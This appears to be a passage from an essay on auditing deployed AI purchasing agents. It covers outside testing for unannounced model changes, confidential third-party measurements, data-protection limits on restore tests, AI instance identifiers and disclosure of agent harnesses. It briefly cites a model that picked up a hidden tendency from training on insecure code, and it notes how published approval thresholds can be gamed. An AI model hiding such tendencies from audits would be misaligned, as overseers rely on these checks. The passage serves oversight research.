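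### Who can see what

No single party can carry out every step of the audit. The purchasing firm can read its notes but rents the model, so it can't inspect the weights or measure activations. The provider can do both, but it has no access to the firm's memory store. It sees only the passages the software retrieves for each request, so it can't tell how a note came to be written or what the agent did with the answer. Even if a thousand requests contain hurried notes, the provider can't know whether these are a fault or the firm's policy.

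The firm can partly make up for this by testing from outside. It could send the model the same hundred prompts every morning and compare the answers. A sudden change would suggest an unannounced upgrade like the one that shifted Gemini's purchases in the mock shop. The April guidance for banks takes a similar approach to vendors' products, relying on continued monitoring and comparison with real outcomes instead of access to the code. But outside tests can miss a tendency that appears only in rare contexts, such as the one in the model trained on insecure code.

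A third-party auditor bound by confidentiality could take two hundred saved contexts from the firm and ask the provider to run them on its own servers and record persona vectors or similar measurements. The provider would share the measurements but not the weights, and only the auditor and the provider's test team would see the firm's contexts. Before an upgrade, the provider could run the same contexts on the old and new models and warn the firm of any changes. It is doubtful that providers would do this for small customers, because each firm's contexts are different and the work done for one would not carry over to the next.

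Personal data is harder to deal with. The notes describe employees, and the saved contexts may include their messages. Data protection law often gives people the right to have such records deleted, but a restore test requires the firm to keep old ones. If an employee has her notes erased in May, the firm can't lawfully restore the complete March memory in June. Removing personal details before storage would spoil the evidence, because those details may have changed the agent's decisions, like the note about skimming novels in the experiment by Dabas and colleagues.

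The firm could replace names with fixed codes, keep the key separately and delete a person's entry from it on request. It would then have to replay a sample of decisions with and without the codes to check that the substitution doesn't alter them. It could also delete most contexts after a few months and keep only those of orders that someone has questioned. The auditor would lose some evidence either way, and under the second option she would have had little from March if the managers hadn't noticed the change until autumn.

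### Identifiers and disclosure of the harness

Outsiders, such as suppliers, have no access to these records. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and co-workers proposed giving each running instance of an AI system, for example one chat session, an identifier that others can look up. They compare it to an aircraft's number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to information about others of its type. Someone dealing with an AI system could use the identifier to find out whether the system has a safety certificate or whom to contact to shut it down. Chan and co-workers consider identifiers most justified for systems that can have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people.

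Identifying each instance helps to trace an act but is a poor basis for auditing values, because the purchasing agent's forty sessions would have forty identifiers but share one set of notes. An audit would need an identifier that points to a configuration, for instance by including the hashes from the firm's inventory. A supplier could then check whether the agent that writes to it today has the same prompt, character file and code as the one that passed a test in spring. The notes would still differ, and the identifier would not show this unless the firm issued a new one every day.

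Better design wouldn't fully remove the objections to identifiers. As with A-corps, few people who want to stay anonymous would sign up voluntarily. A lasting identifier would also let companies link the activities of the person behind the agent across many sites. And an identifier covers only what its issuer has recorded, so a supplier who sees a certificate may trust the agent more than a test on other tasks justifies.

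Yunbei Zhang and co-workers argued in 2026 that researchers should stop comparing agents without disclosing the harness, which Wang and Huang describe as a call for mandatory disclosure. Wang and Huang also cite a study in which Starace ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, and found that the harness could change one model's score by up to 28 points. The evidence on safety is more mixed. In Gringras's study, the harness had little effect on safety on average, and Huyut cites a study by Hu and co-workers in which programming agents broke safety rules about equally often in three harnesses. But averages can hide large effects on particular models, and readers can't check for these unless the publisher names the harness.

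Firms would object more strongly to disclosing the harnesses of agents they actually use. A system prompt may contain trade secrets, and a published list of safety rules helps people who want to get around them. For the purchasing agent, a supplier who knew that a second bid is required only above €5,000 would quote €4,990. The firm could therefore publish only the model's dated version, the name and version of the agent software, the list of tools, whether the agent keeps notes between sessions, and whether it has a reviewer. The auditor would read the prompts and files in full and compute their hashes herself, to confirm that the agent runs on the text the firm shows her.
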